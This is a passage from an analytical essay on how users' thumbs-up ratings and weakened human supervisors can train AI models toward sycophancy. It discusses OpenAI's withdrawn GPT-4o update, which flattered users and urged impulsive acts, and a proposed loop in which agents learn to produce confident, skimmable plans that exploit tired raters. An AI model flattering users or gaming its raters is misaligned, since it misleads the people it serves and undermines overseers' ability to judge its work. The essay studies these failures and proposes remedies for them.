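The researchers found no user in the December sample whose moral judgment had actually become distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because the classifier counted only explicit signs within a single conversation and would have missed gradual changes.

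To find out what users approve of, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate collection of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of risk. The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm:

| Conversations in the rated collection | Share of thumbs-up compared with average |
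|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| User had come to believe something false | Higher |
| User had made a moral judgment against their own values | Much lower |
| User had acted against their own values | Much lower |

Approval is low in the last two rows partly because regret was one of the signs used to place conversations there. The row on false beliefs is more worrying, since people who have been misled may still be satisfied. The ratings don't show that the risky behavior caused the approval, because users chose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message.

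Sharma and colleagues also tested whether such preferences had reached a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best. The share of bad picks changed little when the reward model had more replies to choose from. The AI that graded the replies was unreliable, so the test could have missed a small effect. Still, the result suggests that users' apparent preference for being told what to think doesn't automatically carry over into training in full, though the reward model didn't correct it either.

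### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In one case, user approval did affect a released model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because this early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, it cannot show how much the ratings alone contributed, but it fits the finding by Cheng's team that people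 rate flattering advice more highly.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

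The episode supports part of step 4, since ordinary users' approval can enter training and change an assistant that 500 million people used every week at the time. It also shows how step 5 can happen, because the developer treated approval as evidence of quality and gave less weight to the people who disagreed. But OpenAI doesn't suggest that users' judgment had got worse. People could have enjoyed flattery just as much before chatbots existed, so the case is evidence of how ratings affect training but not of erosion.

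The quick withdrawal is some evidence against step 5. However, the change was sudden, and people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. If users' tastes and an assistant's manner shifted together over ten years, users couldn't make that comparison, and the expert testers' tastes might have shifted too.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavior problems block a release even when users' ratings were good, and to take its testers' impressions more seriously. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also scored replies for sycophancy, using conversations like those on ChatGPT, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, the share of sycophantic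 replies fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update, added tests for emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update. These measures reduce the weight of a user's momentary approval, but they help with eroded judgment only if the people who define sycophancy or unhealthy reliance still have sound judgment themselves.

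### When weaker judges train the system

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the two problems could feed each other. They write about people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and ask for approval along the way. Their argument extends Bainbridge's irony that automation weakens the operators it depends on:

1. People who supervise AI systems for long periods lose skill and attention.
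2. They then approve plans quickly, for instance because the explanation reads smoothly.
3. Developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train on them.
4. The system learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
5. Such outputs call for even less thought, which weakens the supervisors further.

This can happen without any developer intending it. It can occur whenever raters' approval doesn't match the quality of the work, and "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel."

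In the version that concerns emotional labor, Ruth has lost practice at comforting people, gives a thumbs-up to whatever sounds warm, and gets an assistant that asks even less of her. Mitchell and colleagues call their own loop "potential", and the evidence for the emotional version is uneven:

| Link | Evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation weakens people's judgment of caring replies | Studies of other tasks, with mixed results | Inferred |
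| People with weaker judgment give higher ratings to flattering replies | People in general like flattery, but nobody has compared weaker judges with stronger ones | Inferred |
| Ratings change the assistant | Experiments with reward models, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o | Measured |
| A flattering assistant weakens judgment further | People felt more in the right after one chat, but three weeks of flattery had no detectable effect on intellectual humility | Measured only for short-term effects |
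| The cycle repeats and grows | Glickman and Sharot followed a single cycle, using pictures of faces | Inferred |

This would be a problem of erosion only if the first two links held. Without them, training on approval could still produce flattering assistants, as it did at OpenAI, but the cause would be a taste for flattery that people already had.

Supervising an agent also differs from rating a letter. An agent may take hundreds of steps faster than anyone can follow, whereas Ruth can read a draft of the letter to Tom in a minute. Mitchell and colleagues use this difference to answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, so their answer works less well for letters. But a supervisor who approves a bad plan may later find that the agent has deleted the wrong files, whereas condolence letters rarely bring such feedback.

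### Remedies for the ratings

Mitchell and colleagues collect possible remedies from research on automation, several of which could apply to raters. They don't test them.

Before reading the two AI replies she has to compare, a rater could write down who seems to be at fault in a quarrel, or what a grieving man might need to hear. She would then have her own standard for judging the fluent replies. The results of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* at least support hiding AI suggestions until raters have answered.

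Withholding AI help from annotators may do little harm when the subject is emotional. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators working alone agreed with the researchers' verified labels on 81 percent of objective comparisons and 76 percent of subjective ones. With AI help, they agreed on 87 and 77 percent. Adding similar, previously labeled examples raised agreement on subjective comparisons to 84 percent, but agreeing with the researchers more often on matters of taste doesn't necessarily show better judgment.

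Glickman and Sharot's participants gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, but still absorbed its bias through repeated exposure. A rater who reads thousands of AI replies could change her standards in the same way.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, a remedy similar to Bainbridge's. For raters of emotional support, this would mean writing replies themselves or, better, talking to people in distress. They would also need feedback, because people in Kumar's experiment learned little without it. Even with feedback, practice might not improve their ratings, since people who write poor replies may still recognize good ones. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by giving half its raters the practice and comparing their later judgments with the other half's.

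One way for a developer to check raters' approval is to include test quarrels in which the facts clearly favor the absent person, and count how many raters still choose the reply that sides with the user. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for supervisors who spend less and less time on reviews but approve just as much. They would bar anyone who benefits from an output from approving it, and by that rule Ruth's rating of advice about her own quarrel shouldn't count for much.

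Statistical corrections would be less useful if most raters came to prefer flattery. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the correct labels from their noisy ratings. This should help with careless individuals, but a method that learned reliability from the ratings alone could classify the raters who still preferred candor as unreliable. Removing inconsistent annotators has a similar weakness, because it would keep a rater who always chose the flattering reply.

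A planted item needs an answer that doesn't depend on current raters. The answer could come from old ratings, or from people who comfort others for a living and rarely use AI to do it. Either source would favor the standards of one period or profession, which is acceptable for detecting a change but not for deciding whether the change is bad.

**Delayed ratings.** A user might approve of a breakup text when she reads it and regret it a week later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no results. No published experiment seems to have compared immediate with delayed ratings of emotional support.

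The Claude data give a hint of what such an experiment might find. Users who had come to regret a message or a moral judgment gave low ratings, so later ratings should catch some of the harm that immediate ratings miss. Users who had come to believe something false stayed satisfied, so later ratings would probably miss that harm too. If an assistant had convinced Ruth that her sister was the selfish one, Ruth might still be grateful a year later. Researchers would have to ask her what happened as well as how she felt about it, including whether she and her sister were still speaking. Ideally, they would ask her sister too.
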